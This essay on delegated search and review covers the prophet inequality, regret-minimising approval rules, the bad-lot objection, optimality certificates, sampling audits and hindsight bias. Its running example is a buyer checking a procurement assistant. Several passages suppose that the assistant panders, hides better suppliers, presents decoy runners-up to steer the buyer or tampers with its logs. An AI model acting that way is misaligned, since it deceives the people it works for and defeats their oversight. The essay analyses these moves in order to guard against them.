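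The two models therefore imply opposite responses to a proposal that benefits the searcher greatly. The buyer should be stricter about a high commission if the assistant already had a list of suppliers, and more lenient if the commission was the assistant's reason for searching.

### At least half of what full sight would give

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, use a result from gambling theory to work out how much a reviewer can lose by delegating to a searcher with completely different interests. A gambler sees prizes one at a time and must take or give up each before seeing the next. A prophet knows all the prizes in advance and takes the largest. According to a theorem called the prophet inequality, a gambler who knows the odds can average at least half as much as the prophet by taking the first prize above a suitable threshold.

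The searcher will propose the project it likes most among those that meet the reviewer's threshold. A gambler with the same threshold would take the same project if offered the projects in the searcher's order of preference, starting with its favorite. The reviewer doesn't know this order, but the guarantee holds for any order. The argument, ignoring ties, is as follows.

1. Let M be the value to the reviewer of the best project the searcher has found. She sets the threshold θ so that M exceeds it half the time.
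2. Half the time, then, she gets a project worth at least θ, which contributes θ/2 to her average.
3. She also gets the amount by which the project exceeds θ. For any given project, there is at least a 50 percent chance that none of the others qualifies. If none does and this project qualifies, the searcher has to propose it. She therefore collects at least half of each project's average excess over θ.
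4. M is never greater than θ plus the excesses of all the projects added together. Her average is therefore at least half the average of M.

In some cases the buyer can't get much more than half of what she would get if she saw every option. Suppose one supplier is certain to be worth 1, and another has a 1 percent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. If she could see what both were worth, she would get 1.99 on average. If the assistant always prefers the safe supplier, she gets 1 on average whether she permits or forbids that supplier.

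Usually, though, she can do much better. In the example with ten projects, the threshold in the proof is 0.93, which gives her only 0.48 on average, less than she would get with no standard. A reviewer who knows the distribution should calculate the best threshold for it, here 0.73. The theorem guarantees that the result will be at least half of what she would get with full sight.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that a single threshold gives a stronger guarantee, 1 − 1/e or about 63 percent, when the two sides' values are unrelated and vary continuously. If the reviewer can also see the searcher's gain, a standard that rises with that gain guarantees close to 74.5 percent in wide searches.

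To set the threshold, the reviewer needs to know N and how projects' values to her are distributed, but not what the searcher wants. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how much effort the searcher made matters more than knowing how good the proposal is for the searcher. A mistake about N can greatly reduce the value she gets. If she sets the threshold at 0.93 for ten projects and the searcher has found only two, she gets 0.13 on average, about 19 percent of what she would have gotten if she had seen both projects.

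### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only if the reviewer can check what the proposal is worth to her. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2022) considers a reviewer who can't check this and can only permit or rule out particular options beforehand. Suppose each of ten numbered suppliers has a 10 percent chance of being worth about 1 to a buyer and is otherwise worth nothing, and her assistant always prefers the highest-numbered supplier. If the buyer could see what every supplier was worth, she would find a good one 65 percent of the time. But she can only permit a list, and the assistant picks the highest-numbered supplier on it, which is good only 10 percent of the time. If she could test the proposed supplier and refuse a bad one, the assistant would have to propose a good one whenever it had one.

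Many reviewers fall between these extremes, because they can check a proposal but only by spending time or money. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025), the searcher may misreport values if it thinks an inspection is unlikely. No rule then guarantees the reviewer a fixed share of the value they would get by seeing every alternative, according to the summary of the results in Hajiaghayi and Shin's *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025). This makes the prophet inequality less reassuring, since most real checks take time or money.

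The searcher must also be able to compare all its options before it proposes one. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) studies searchers who can't, such as headhunters who have to put each candidate forward or let them go before seeing the next.

- This week's candidate is worth 8 to the company with a probability of 25 percent and otherwise 1. The headhunter gains 3 in either case.
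- Next week's candidate is worth 4 to the company. The headhunter gains 16 with a probability of 25 percent and otherwise 2.

A company that did its own search would get 5 on average by hiring this week's candidate if they are worth 8 and waiting otherwise. If it promises to accept anyone next week, the headhunter always waits in the hope of gaining 16, and the company gets 4. The company's best rule is to accept this week's candidate only if they are worth 8 and next week's only if the headhunter gains 2. This yields 4.25, but the company must sometimes turn away a candidate worth 4 because the headhunter would gain too much. With N candidates, the guaranteed share can fall to the order of 1/N, but only if the headhunter's possible gains differ enormously.

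Other recent work extends the guarantee to reviewers who approve several options at once. A buyer might want five suppliers, with no more than two from any country. For limits of this type, *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (2026) gives a rule that ignores the searcher's gains but guarantees as much as any fixed rule without lotteries can, even one that uses those gains. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (2026) covers a broader class, including every limit under which a permitted set of suppliers stays permitted if the buyer drops one. Earlier work had guaranteed a reviewer about 11 percent across this class. Such a guarantee is possible because her searcher sees every option before proposing. A gambler can secure a fixed share under some of these limits, such as a total budget, but no fixed share holds for a gambler under all of them.

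These results don't change what the reviewer can expect from a single choice, but competition between searchers does. Hajiaghayi and Shin report a 2025 result by Bechtel and Dughmi for several searchers with similar pools, where only the searcher whose proposal wins gains anything. The reviewer's share approaches 100 percent as the number of searchers grows. The buyer may therefore gain more from asking a second assistant than from refining her standard for the first.

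### A reviewer who knows nothing about the pool

A regulator facing a new industry may not know how many mergers are possible or what they are worth. Hajiaghayi and Shin point out that, with a single searcher, no rule set without this knowledge can guarantee her a fixed share of the value she would get if she saw every option. If she sets any minimum above zero, every merger might fall just below it. If she sets no minimum, the searcher might propose a nearly worthless merger while hiding an excellent one.

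Guo and Shmaya (2022), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, therefore measure the reviewer's loss as regret, which is the value of the best project the searcher had minus the average value the reviewer gets under her rule. They look for the rule that minimizes the largest possible regret.

Suppose values to both sides can be anything from 0 to 1, and the searcher proposes a project worth 0.5 to the reviewer and 1 to itself. If her rule approves the project, the searcher may be hiding one worth 1 to her, so her regret is 0.5. If her rule rejects it, it may have been the only project, and her regret is the same. No rule can therefore guarantee regret below 0.5, and accepting only projects worth at least 0.5 to her keeps regret from exceeding that. In the earlier example, this minimum would give her 0.56 on average with two projects and 0.75 with ten. The best minimum for each case would give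 her 0.59 and 0.83, so she seems to lose little by using a rule that doesn't depend on N.

If every project gives the searcher a known minimum benefit, a lottery can reduce the reviewer's regret. Suppose that minimum is 0.2. The best rule always approves projects worth more than about 0.56 to the reviewer and approves any other project with probability 0.2/u, where u is the project's benefit to the searcher. A weaker project that gives the searcher 0.8 therefore has a 25 percent chance of approval. Since proposing any weaker project gives the searcher 0.2 on average, the searcher has no reason to hide the one the reviewer would like best. The largest possible regret falls to about 0.44.

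The reviewer does better if the searcher can propose several projects. In the earlier example, the searcher has a project worth 0.5 to her and 1 to itself. It may also have one worth 1 to her and nothing to itself. If it proposes only the first, she approves it with probability one half. If it proposes both, she tosses a coin to choose between them. The searcher gets 0.5 on average either way, so it is willing to reveal both, and her regret is 0.25 in each case. Guo and Shmaya prove that 0.25 is the lowest worst-case regret she can guarantee, and that two proposals are enough to achieve it. The second proposal helps because she can approve it when she doesn't approve the first, instead of getting nothing.

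Demanding more options is less reliable. Armstrong and Vickers note that a reviewer who knew the searcher had exactly two projects could insist on seeing both and choose the better one. But she rarely knows the number, and a searcher with only one real project may be able to invent a slightly worse version of it as the second.

### Would she really refuse?

All these rules depend on the reviewer keeping her word when she would rather break it. Suppose she has announced a minimum of 0.73. The searcher brings a project worth 0.60 and tells her that nothing else qualifies either. Refusing leaves her with nothing, so she is tempted to approve. If the searcher expects her to give in, it will bring its favourite every time, and her average will fall from 0.83 to 0.50.

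With ten projects, she would rarely have to carry out the threat, because at least one project qualifies in 96 percent of searches. With two projects, for which the best minimum is 0.33, none qualifies in 11 percent of searches. The threshold used to prove the prophet inequality is much harder to stick to, because it leaves her with nothing in half of all searches.

Refusing is easier for a reviewer with a decent fallback. A buyer whose current supplier is worth 0.55 loses only 0.05 by turning down one worth 0.60. Refusing is also easier for a regulator that handles many mergers under published guidelines, because one exception would affect what firms propose next. A buyer with a single order to place and a production line waiting for housings has little reason to refuse, and the assistant can probably predict this.

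Other rules require the reviewer to make different promises. In Armstrong and Vickers's model, she may have to approve a project that harms her when search is costly, even though the searcher has already done the work. Guo and Shmaya's coin toss sometimes requires her to approve the worse of two projects while the better one is still on offer. They show that if she can commit to rejecting everything but not to approving the worse project, allowing several proposals is no better for her than allowing one.

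Armstrong and Vickers doubted that anyone could commit to a lottery in practice. Guo and Shmaya reply with a case from Ross's 1986 survey of twelve large manufacturers. An employee had several ways to cut a heater's energy costs but could advocate only one. Medium-sized projects went to a corporate committee and needed enthusiastic support from managers, who cared more about new markets than about saving energy, so he proposed a small project. The case shows that a low chance of approval can change what people propose, but here the low chance came from the managers' own priorities, not from a reviewer deliberately leaving the decision to chance.

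Guo and Shmaya also cite a 1995 finding by Poterba and Summers that American companies demand returns on investment projects well above their cost of capital. Companies would do this if they were trying to influence what their managers propose, as in these models, or if they had learned to distrust the forecasts for winning projects because of the optimizer's curse. The finding is therefore only weak evidence for the first explanation.

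### Recommending what will be approved

A searcher can also distort its recommendation even when it ranks the options exactly as the reviewer does. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) calls this pandering. In its model, the reviewer knows which options exist but can't verify their values, and the searcher would rather see any of them approved than none.

Suppose the assistant could recommend either of two new suppliers. The well-known one is worth either 0.9 or 0.2 to the buyer, with equal probability, and the little-known one either 0.5 or 0.1. The company's current supplier is worth 0.52. The assistant knows the true values and wants the buyer to choose the better of the two new suppliers, but gains nothing if the buyer keeps the current one.

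An honest assistant would recommend the little-known firm only when it is worth 0.5 and the well-known one is worth 0.2. The buyer would infer this from the recommendation and keep her current supplier, which is worth 0.52. The assistant therefore recommends the well-known firm even in that case. The buyer accepts because that firm is worth 0.55 on average, so she sometimes ends up with a supplier worth 0.2 when she and the assistant would both have preferred the one worth 0.5.

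| What the buyer does | What the assistant does | Buyer's average |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each recommendation on its merits | Always recommends the well-known firm | 0.550 |
| Commits to approving every recommendation | Recommends the better firm | 0.625 |
| Commits to approving the well-known firm always and the little-known one half the time | Recommends the better firm | 0.628 |

The last row illustrates a result Guo and Shmaya attribute to Che and colleagues, in which the reviewer benefits from randomizing between a default option and the recommendation. Here she must commit to sometimes approving a firm slightly worse than her fallback, whereas the earlier rules had her refuse useful projects. A buyer who sees only well-known suppliers recommended shouldn't conclude that the little-known ones were worse, because the assistant may just have learned which recommendations she approves.

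### Approval as routine

A reviewer may also do best by not using her veto. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A reviewer who knows much less than the searcher may keep formal authority but approve nearly everything, which gives the searcher real authority. As Armstrong and Vickers describe the argument, giving up control can benefit the reviewer because it encourages the searcher to develop projects and gather information about them.

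A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the buyer studies the market herself in a share E of cases and finds a supplier worth 1. In the remaining cases she approves whatever the assistant proposes, which is worth 0.8 to her, if it has found anything. The assistant's work is wasted whenever she does her own study, so suppose it puts in less effort and finds a supplier with probability 1 − E. Her average is then

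E + 0.8(1 − E)<sup>2</sup>

She gets 0.80 if she never studies the market, but only 0.69, before counting her own time, if she studies it in 30 percent of cases. She would have to study it in more than 75 percent of cases to do better than approving everything. The result depends on how strongly the assistant reacts. A program that searches equally hard whether or not she studies the market would give her no such reason to avoid studying it.

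This argument requires a commitment too, because a reviewer will want to veto a proposal if she happens to learn that it is bad. Armstrong and Vickers cite Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in which a reviewer refrains from vetoing such projects because she deals with the searcher repeatedly and wants the searcher to keep looking.

A strict reviewer may approve every proposal she receives, because a searcher that faces a firm and well-known standard doesn't bother to propose anything that fails it. An auditor who finds that the buyer approved all of the last hundred proposals therefore can't tell from that record alone whether she read them. The auditor would learn more by checking what each supplier was worth when the buyer approved it. If she enforced a minimum of 0.73, all hundred should have been worth at least that much, whereas if she routinely approved whatever was proposed, some would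 probably have fallen well below it.

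## Checking that nothing better was passed over

A buyer who enforces a firm standard can be fairly confident that the suppliers she approves meet it, but she still doesn't know whether the assistant passed over a better supplier. Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar problem, whether the best theory anyone has proposed is likely to be true.

### The best of a bad lot

People often reason from evidence to whatever would explain it best. Someone who comes home to a broken lock and missing valuables, for example, concludes that a burglar has been in. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen objected that anyone who reasons this way can choose only among the explanations that people have thought of, and the one they choose may be "the best of a bad lot".

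1. Weighing the evidence shows at most which of the proposed explanations is best. Nobody can compare them with explanations that nobody has proposed.
2. To believe an explanation is to think it more likely true than not.
3. The best explanation in a set can be more likely true than not only if the set is more likely than not to contain the truth.
4. Anyone who believes the best explanation must therefore already think that the set probably contains the truth, and the ranking gives no reason to think so.

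Van Fraassen considers three replies. The first is that people have a natural gift for thinking of the right range of explanations. He answers that evolution selected for survival in the past, which doesn't make new theories likely to be true. The second is that scientists have to choose among the theories they have. He answers that circumstances can force people to act on the best option open to them, but can't force them to believe it is a good one. In an example he takes from William James, a walker must either jump a crevasse or spend a probably fatal night on the mountain, and she may sensibly jump even if she expects to fall.

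The third reply weakens the rule, so that explaining the evidence well only makes a theory more likely. Van Fraassen responds that many theories nobody has formulated would explain the evidence equally well. These theories contradict one another, so most must be false, and nothing distinguishes ours from the rest. He admits he thinks he knows what is wrong with this response, but maintains that it succeeds against the rule on the rule's own terms.

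Peter Lipton, in *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993), divided the argument into two premises. The ranking premise is that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have generated by likelihood, but that this ranking doesn't show how likely the top theory is. The no-privilege premise is that scientists have no good reason to think they tend to generate true theories. Lipton made two replies to the argument, and Finnur Dellsén rejects both in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (2017).

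Lipton's first reply was that scientists can compare a theory with its negation. One of the two must be true, so ranking the theory first means judging it more likely true than not. Dellsén points out that the negation "there was no burglary" explains neither the broken lock nor the missing valuables. Any theory that explained them, however far-fetched, would rank above its negation.

The second reply was that the two premises conflict. Scientists use background theories to rank new ones, and the ranking is reliable only if those background theories are roughly true. The background theories were chosen by ranking too, so scientists must be good at generating true theories. Dellsén distinguishes two meanings of "reliable". If it means following the evidence, scientists can rank reliably even with false background theories, because evidence can mislead. If it means ranking the truer theory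 first, then geologists who had good evidence against continental drift were unreliable, and a critic has no reason to grant the premise that scientists rank reliably.

Jonah Schupbach has argued that the objection faults a form of inference for having bad premises, which would undermine any inference. Dellsén answers with a case in which the premises are true but the conclusion is still improbable. Someone hears scratching in the wall, notices that the cheese is gone, and considers three explanations: a prank, a hallucination, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three but still very unlikely, because the likely explanation, a mouse, isn't among them.

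Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, proposes amending the rule to require justified belief that the explanation is the best of all those *easily available*. He imagines waking up to a mess in the kitchen and blaming a roommate he is angry with, without considering that his other roommate is just as likely to have made it. That explanation counts as easily available because he would have thought of it after calming down or asking a friend. Requiring him to consider a minimum number of explanations wouldn't help, since an angry person could think of seven and still leave out the one that matters. Likewise, an assistant may examine three hundred suppliers and still skip an obvious one, so examining many options doesn't prove that the search was careful.

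### Theories that nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford bases a similar worry on history. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he explains that scientists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's and on to today's. At each stage, the evidence they already had also supported the later theories, but nobody had conceived of them yet. If this has happened throughout the history of science, it is probably happening now. Stanford accepts that the historical evidence for this conclusion is fallible.

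One objection, which Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, discusses, is that what individual scientists fail to conceive, science as a whole may still find. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, develops a different one, based on a formula that also applies to suppliers. Suppose that before any search, the probability that no serious rival exists is p. If a rival does exist, a search finds it with probability s, which Dellsén calls the search's sensitivity. When the search finds nothing, the probability that there is nothing to find rises to

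p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

If p is 0.2 and s is 0.9, the result is about 0.71. So a search that finds no rival can make it likely that none exists, even for someone who was 80% sure beforehand that one did. If s is only 0.5, the result is 0.33.

Nobody can measure s directly, but Dellsén lists four signs that it is high: people can readily imagine alternatives in the subject, scientists are willing to look for them, many capable people are working on the subject, and they have had a long time. Stanford's historical cases are weaker evidence about a present theory if more people have searched for rivals to it, and for longer.

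The philosopher Richard Dawid makes a related claim in his No Alternatives Argument, that a long and fruitless search for rivals to a theory counts in the theory's favour. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) identifies an obvious weakness in this argument, that people may be overlooking a rival because their imagination is limited. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) states that cautious scientists usually claim only that a theory is the best among the alternatives, and argues that the only practical way to rule out other explanations of a theory's unexpected success is to develop more rival approaches.

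### From theories to suppliers

Van Fraassen's main point also applies to the buyer. An assistant who ranks forty offers correctly has shown which of them is best, but the ranking contains no information about a forty-first offer and doesn't show that any of the forty is good. Stathis Psillos had challenged van Fraassen to show that the truth is more likely to lie outside the set of theories considered. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, reply that van Fraassen need only ask for reasons to think it lies inside. Similarly, an auditor who doubts that a supplier is the best available doesn't have to name a better one, because the buyer made the claim and needs grounds for it.

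Other parts of the argument don't carry over to choosing a housing. A theory is false if it contradicts a true one outside the set, but an acceptable housing stays acceptable when a better one turns up. The buyer can also test a housing more directly than anyone can test a theory about unobservable particles. Iranzo (2001) argues in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations* that even in science, justification for believing an explanation doesn't depend on comparing it with rivals. That claim is controversial for theories, but a pressure test can uncontroversially justify accepting a housing without comparing it with others.

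Having to choose also matters more in decisions than in judging theories, where van Fraassen says it is a poor reason for belief. A buyer whose production line is about to stop has a good reason to buy housings, and she can approve the best offer she could get by Friday without believing that it is the best on the market. The only mistake would be for her or someone else to later read her signature as a claim about the market.

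It may also be easier to check every possible supplier than every possible theory. A trade register might list every licensed firm in the country, so if the order specifies a licensed firm, somebody could in principle check them all. A reviewer can sometimes get much of the benefit of that with far less work.

### A proof that covers the whole pool

Suppose the pump company wants to plan a week's production. A batch of large pumps earns €5,000 and a batch of small pumps €4,000. Every batch needs one day on a moulding machine, and the machines provide ten days a week between them. A large batch needs two days of assembly and a small one needs one day, out of sixteen available. With x large batches and y small ones, and earnings in thousands of euros, the problem is to

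maximise 5x + 4y, subject to x + y ≤ 10, 2x + y ≤ 16, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

A planner proposes six large batches and four small ones, which would earn 46. The plan uses exactly ten days of moulding and sixteen of assembly, so it is feasible. To show that no plan earns more, the planner adds three times the first limit to the second:

3(x + y) + (2x + y) ≤ 3 × 10 + 16

The left side is 5x + 4y, which is what the company earns, and the right side is 46, so every plan within the limits earns at most 46. The manager can check this in a minute without looking at any other plan, even though there are infinitely many if the factory can make part of a batch.

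This is a certificate supporting the claim that the plan is the best available. It works regardless of the planner's interests or how many plans the planner tried. Like a checked proof of a theorem, it doesn't show that the search was sound. The multipliers 3 and 1 come from matching the earnings from each kind of batch. If a is the multiplier for moulding and b is the multiplier for assembly, then a + 2b = 5 and a + b = 4. A theorem called strong duality guarantees that whenever a problem of this kind has a best plan, there are multipliers that prove the plan is best.

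Even a certificate that gives a loose bound is useful. Multiplying the first limit by 4 and the second by ½, then adding them, gives 5x + 4.5y ≤ 48, so no plan can earn more than 48. A manager who saw only this proof would know that the proposed plan was at most €2,000 short of the best.

The proof covers only the plans and values in the model. If small pumps earn €6,000 a batch, ten batches would bring in €60,000, more than the €54,000 from the plan the manager approved. She would also have to reconsider if the company could rent another moulding machine.

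Many problems have no such structure. Suppose a van has to visit twenty towns and return to its depot in one of them. There are about 60 million billion possible routes. A single route shorter than 500 kilometres proves that one exists, but a proof that none exists has to rule out all the routes somehow.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class where every "no" has one. A proof is short if its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The question about routes is one of the hardest in NP, meaning that a computer can quickly translate any other NP question into it. If every "no" about routes had a short proof, so would every "no" to every question in NP, and the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, though nobody has proved it.

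Christos Papadimitriou and Kenneth Steiglitz showed in the 1970s that deciding whether a given route can be beaten is just as hard in this sense. So a reviewer shouldn't expect everyone who finds an optimal answer to have a short proof that it is optimal.

This limit applies to methods that must work for every case, and particular cases can go much better. In 2009, David Applegate and colleagues published a program and data that certify that a tour of 85,900 points, a problem from computer chip design, is the shortest possible. The original proof had taken about 136 years of processor time.

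The buyer of housings can't write down a formula for a supplier's value, so she will rarely get a full certificate. She may get a partial one on price. If the plastic in each housing costs every firm at least €3.60, and no firm sells below the cost of its materials, nobody can undercut an offer of €3.70 by more than ten cents.

### Fifty-nine random options

Without a certificate, the reviewer can check a random sample of the pool. Suppose the buyer draws 59 offers at random from the whole pool, evaluates them, and finds that none beats the assistant's choice. If more than 5 percent of the pool were better, each draw would have less than a 95 percent chance of missing the better offers, and the chance of all 59 missing them would be less than 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 4.8 percent. She can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 5 percent of the pool beats the choice.

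| Largest share of the pool that may be better (95 percent confidence) | Random options needed, none of them better |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are enough for a pool of any size, but they only support the claim that the option is probably near the top, which is weaker than "best available". In a pool of 1,000 firms, up to 50 could still be better.

The sample only counts better options, so it doesn't limit how much better the firms it missed could be. If one firm in a thousand would save the company ten times as much as the chosen one, a sample of 59 would miss it 94 percent of the time. The sample also provides no evidence about options that weren't on the list, such as a firm that appears in no directory or the company moulding its own housings.

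The buyer also needs fresh evaluations of the sampled offers and the chosen one, for the same reason she needed a fresh score to avoid the optimizer's curse. If the assistant scored the whole pool and chose the offer with the highest score, no sampled offer can have a higher one, so she would learn nothing new by comparing those scores.

The sample can be expensive if it requires fresh evaluations. At €200 a firm, 59 checks cost €11,800, more than a quarter of the value of a €41,000 order. For a single order, checking the assistant this way is also about as much work as replacing it, because she could take the best of the 59 random offers she evaluated, which has a 95 percent chance of being in the top 5 percent of the pool.

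Sampling makes more sense over many orders. Suppose the assistant logs the offers it rejects, and for each of 59 orders the buyer picks one rejected offer at random and has it evaluated. If none beats the offer she approved for that order, she can say with 95 percent confidence that, on average over those orders, at most about 5 percent of the rejected offers were better. This is evidence only about the "best examined" claim, because the log contains only what the assistant looked at. The log must be complete, and the assistant must not be able to alter it once it knows which entry she will check. As with random audits of statistical tests, the evidence loses its value if whoever ran the search can influence which item is drawn.

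### A second search

The buyer could also have someone else search for a better supplier. Unlike a random sample, a second search can reach firms that appear on no list. Dellsén's formula shows how much she learns if that search finds no better supplier.

Suppose she initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that no better firm exists. If one does exist, each search has an 80 percent chance of finding and recognising it. In the middle columns of the table, the searches are independent. In the last two columns, there is a 10 percent chance that the better firm is one no searcher would find, perhaps because it has no website, and the searches are otherwise independent.

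| Searches that found nothing better | Chance of missing a better firm, independent searches | Probability that none exists | Chance of missing a better firm, shared blind spot | Probability that none exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 56% | 20% | 56% |
| 2 | 4% | 86% | 11% | 69% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 97% | 10% | 71% |

If the searches share a blind spot, even a hundred of them would leave the probability at about 71 percent. So the buyer should care more about how the second search differs from the first than about how thorough it is. A colleague who uses another directory, or calls pump makers to ask where they buy their housings, could find firms that a repeat of the first search would miss.

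If both searchers keep lists, she can compare them to estimate how many suppliers both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking the ones they catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Say the first search found 40 suppliers and the second found 30, with 24 on both lists. The second search found 60 percent of the suppliers on the first list. If it also found 60 percent of the whole pool, its 30 suppliers imply a pool of about 50. The two searches found 46 different suppliers between them, so they probably missed about four.

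This estimate also depends on the two searchers working independently. If both relied on the same directory, their lists would overlap heavily and the pool would look smaller than it is. A large overlap can therefore mean either that they found nearly everything or that they looked in the same place.

People who work separately don't necessarily make independent errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but several versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different people tend to make mistakes in the same places.

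If an independent search finds no better offer, that supports "best available" to the extent that the search could have found what the first one missed. It offers less support for "best examined", since the second searcher may never come across an offer that the first searcher found and hid. The buyer can make this less likely by giving the second searcher the first searcher's log.

### Runners-up that the searcher picked

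Many searchers attach a few rejected options to their proposal. The buyer might see the recommended firm alongside two others, which looks more open than showing her only one. But if the assistant picked the other two, it could have picked weak ones, so she still can't tell whether it is hiding a better offer.

If the reviewer prefers one of the runners-up to the recommended firm, then the claim that the recommended firm was the best one examined is false by her standards. If she prefers neither, she has learned only that it beats those two. In Guo and Shmaya's model, a second proposal helped the reviewer because her approval rule gave the searcher a reason to reveal the project she would like best. Simply asking for three options gives the searcher no such reason.

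The choice of runners-up might also influence her. Suppose the assistant wants her to choose the first of these firms.

| Firm | Price | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | €4.10 | 21 days |
| Rival | €3.70 | 28 days |
| Decoy | €4.20 | 23 days |

The decoy is worse than the recommended firm on both counts, but it is faster than the rival. It shouldn't affect the choice between the other two, because no sensible buyer would want it. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding an option like this made people more likely to choose the option that was better than it in every respect. This is called the decoy effect, or the attraction effect.

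Later researchers had trouble reproducing the attraction effect outside a narrow setting. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that the effect could appear when every feature of a product was described with numbers, but typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that nobody should expect the effect when people already have strong preferences or can't easily see that one option dominates another.

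The failed replications are a good reason to doubt that decoys have much influence on everyday shopping. They are less reassuring for a buyer who reads a table of prices and delivery times, because the effect has appeared most often with tables of numbers. She can protect herself by deciding how much she would pay to avoid a week's delay before she sees any offers. Even if the decoy doesn't affect her, it is still poor evidence about the offers she didn't see.

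### Giving other options an advocate

Henry Kissinger liked to joke that officials who wanted to keep a policy would present it to the president alongside two alternatives, nuclear war and surrender. In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a remedy in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*. One failure he described was that advisers settle their disagreements among themselves and then bring the president a unanimous recommendation. He wanted the president to hear different advisers argue for different policies.

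George set three conditions. No advocate should have a large advantage in information, staff, influence or bargaining skill. The president has to take part and keep the debate orderly. The advocates also need enough time to answer one another. A "custodian", probably the national security adviser, would help weak advocates and find someone to speak for an option that nobody was defending.

The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole later gave a reason why this could work better than using one neutral investigator. Suppose an organisation can base an investigator's reward only on its final decision. If the investigator finds one strong argument for a change and one against it, the two cancel out and the organisation does nothing, as it would if the investigator had found nothing. An investigator who has found one argument therefore has little reason to look for the other, or to reveal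 it. If there are two advocates instead, and each gains when their own side wins, both have a reason to look. In the buyer's case, a colleague who wanted to show that the recommended firm was the wrong choice would have a reason to search the log for a better offer.

I. M. Destler published a comment in the same journal issue on the limits and costs of George's proposal. Some of these are easy to see. The debate takes up the time of the decision-maker, who has the least to spare and often delegated the search for that reason. A president who dislikes open argument can ignore the arrangement. The national security adviser usually has strong opinions about policy and may not want to act as a neutral custodian. An option that nobody has thought of has no advocate, so the bad lot remains a problem. Multiple advocacy is probably better evidence that a choice was soundly made than that it was the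 best available.

Dissent can also turn into a ritual. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, wrote in 1968 that once George Ball began to express doubts about the Vietnam War, his colleagues encouraged him to become the resident devil's advocate. Ball could feel that he had spoken up and the others could feel that they had listened, but the policy stayed the same. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups in which one member really disagreed with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The groups with real disagreement produced more and better solutions. A buyer who wants a serious challenge to the assistant's choice is therefore better off finding a colleague who already prefers another firm than asking someone to pretend.

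## Reviewing a decision after it was made

The buyer can test a sample batch, commission a second search or find a colleague who disagrees, but only before she signs. An auditor who arrives eight months later, after the housings have cracked, has a harder job because the offers that the assistant rejected have expired and some of the firms have changed their prices or closed. Even with a complete list of offers, the auditor would have to reconstruct how each one looked when the buyer made her decision. The buyer now knows about the cracks and can't easily recall how unlikely they seemed then.

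The auditor has the outcome and the buyer's written explanation, neither of which existed when the buyer chose. But the buyer wrote the explanation after the housings failed, so she could pick the reasons that look best in light of the cracks, just as a researcher can pick among analyses after seeing the results. A short note dated before the order would be better evidence.

### Knowing how it turned out

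Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's estimate of how likely it was. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the passage, while others also read a final sentence stating which of four possible outcomes had occurred. Three of the four versions of that sentence were false. All the students then gave a probability for each outcome.

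Students who read only the passage gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who had also read that the British won gave it 57 percent. Reading an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons of this kind, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The students also weighed the evidence differently depending on the outcome they had read. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read of a British victory rated the relevance of this line at 5.78 out of 7, while those who had read of a Gurka victory rated it at 4.11.

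Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, knowing it still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed what others who didn't know the outcome had answered, and knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points. An auditor who thinks any sensible buyer would have foreseen the cracks is making the same kind of guess.

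Replications have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment as part of a study with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all the comparisons, the effect was only about 0.12. One null result is a weak reason to doubt that hindsight bias exists, since it had featured in more than 800 papers by 2012, on subjects from medical diagnosis to labour disputes. But the result is a better reason not to assume that an auditor's estimate will be off by ten points.

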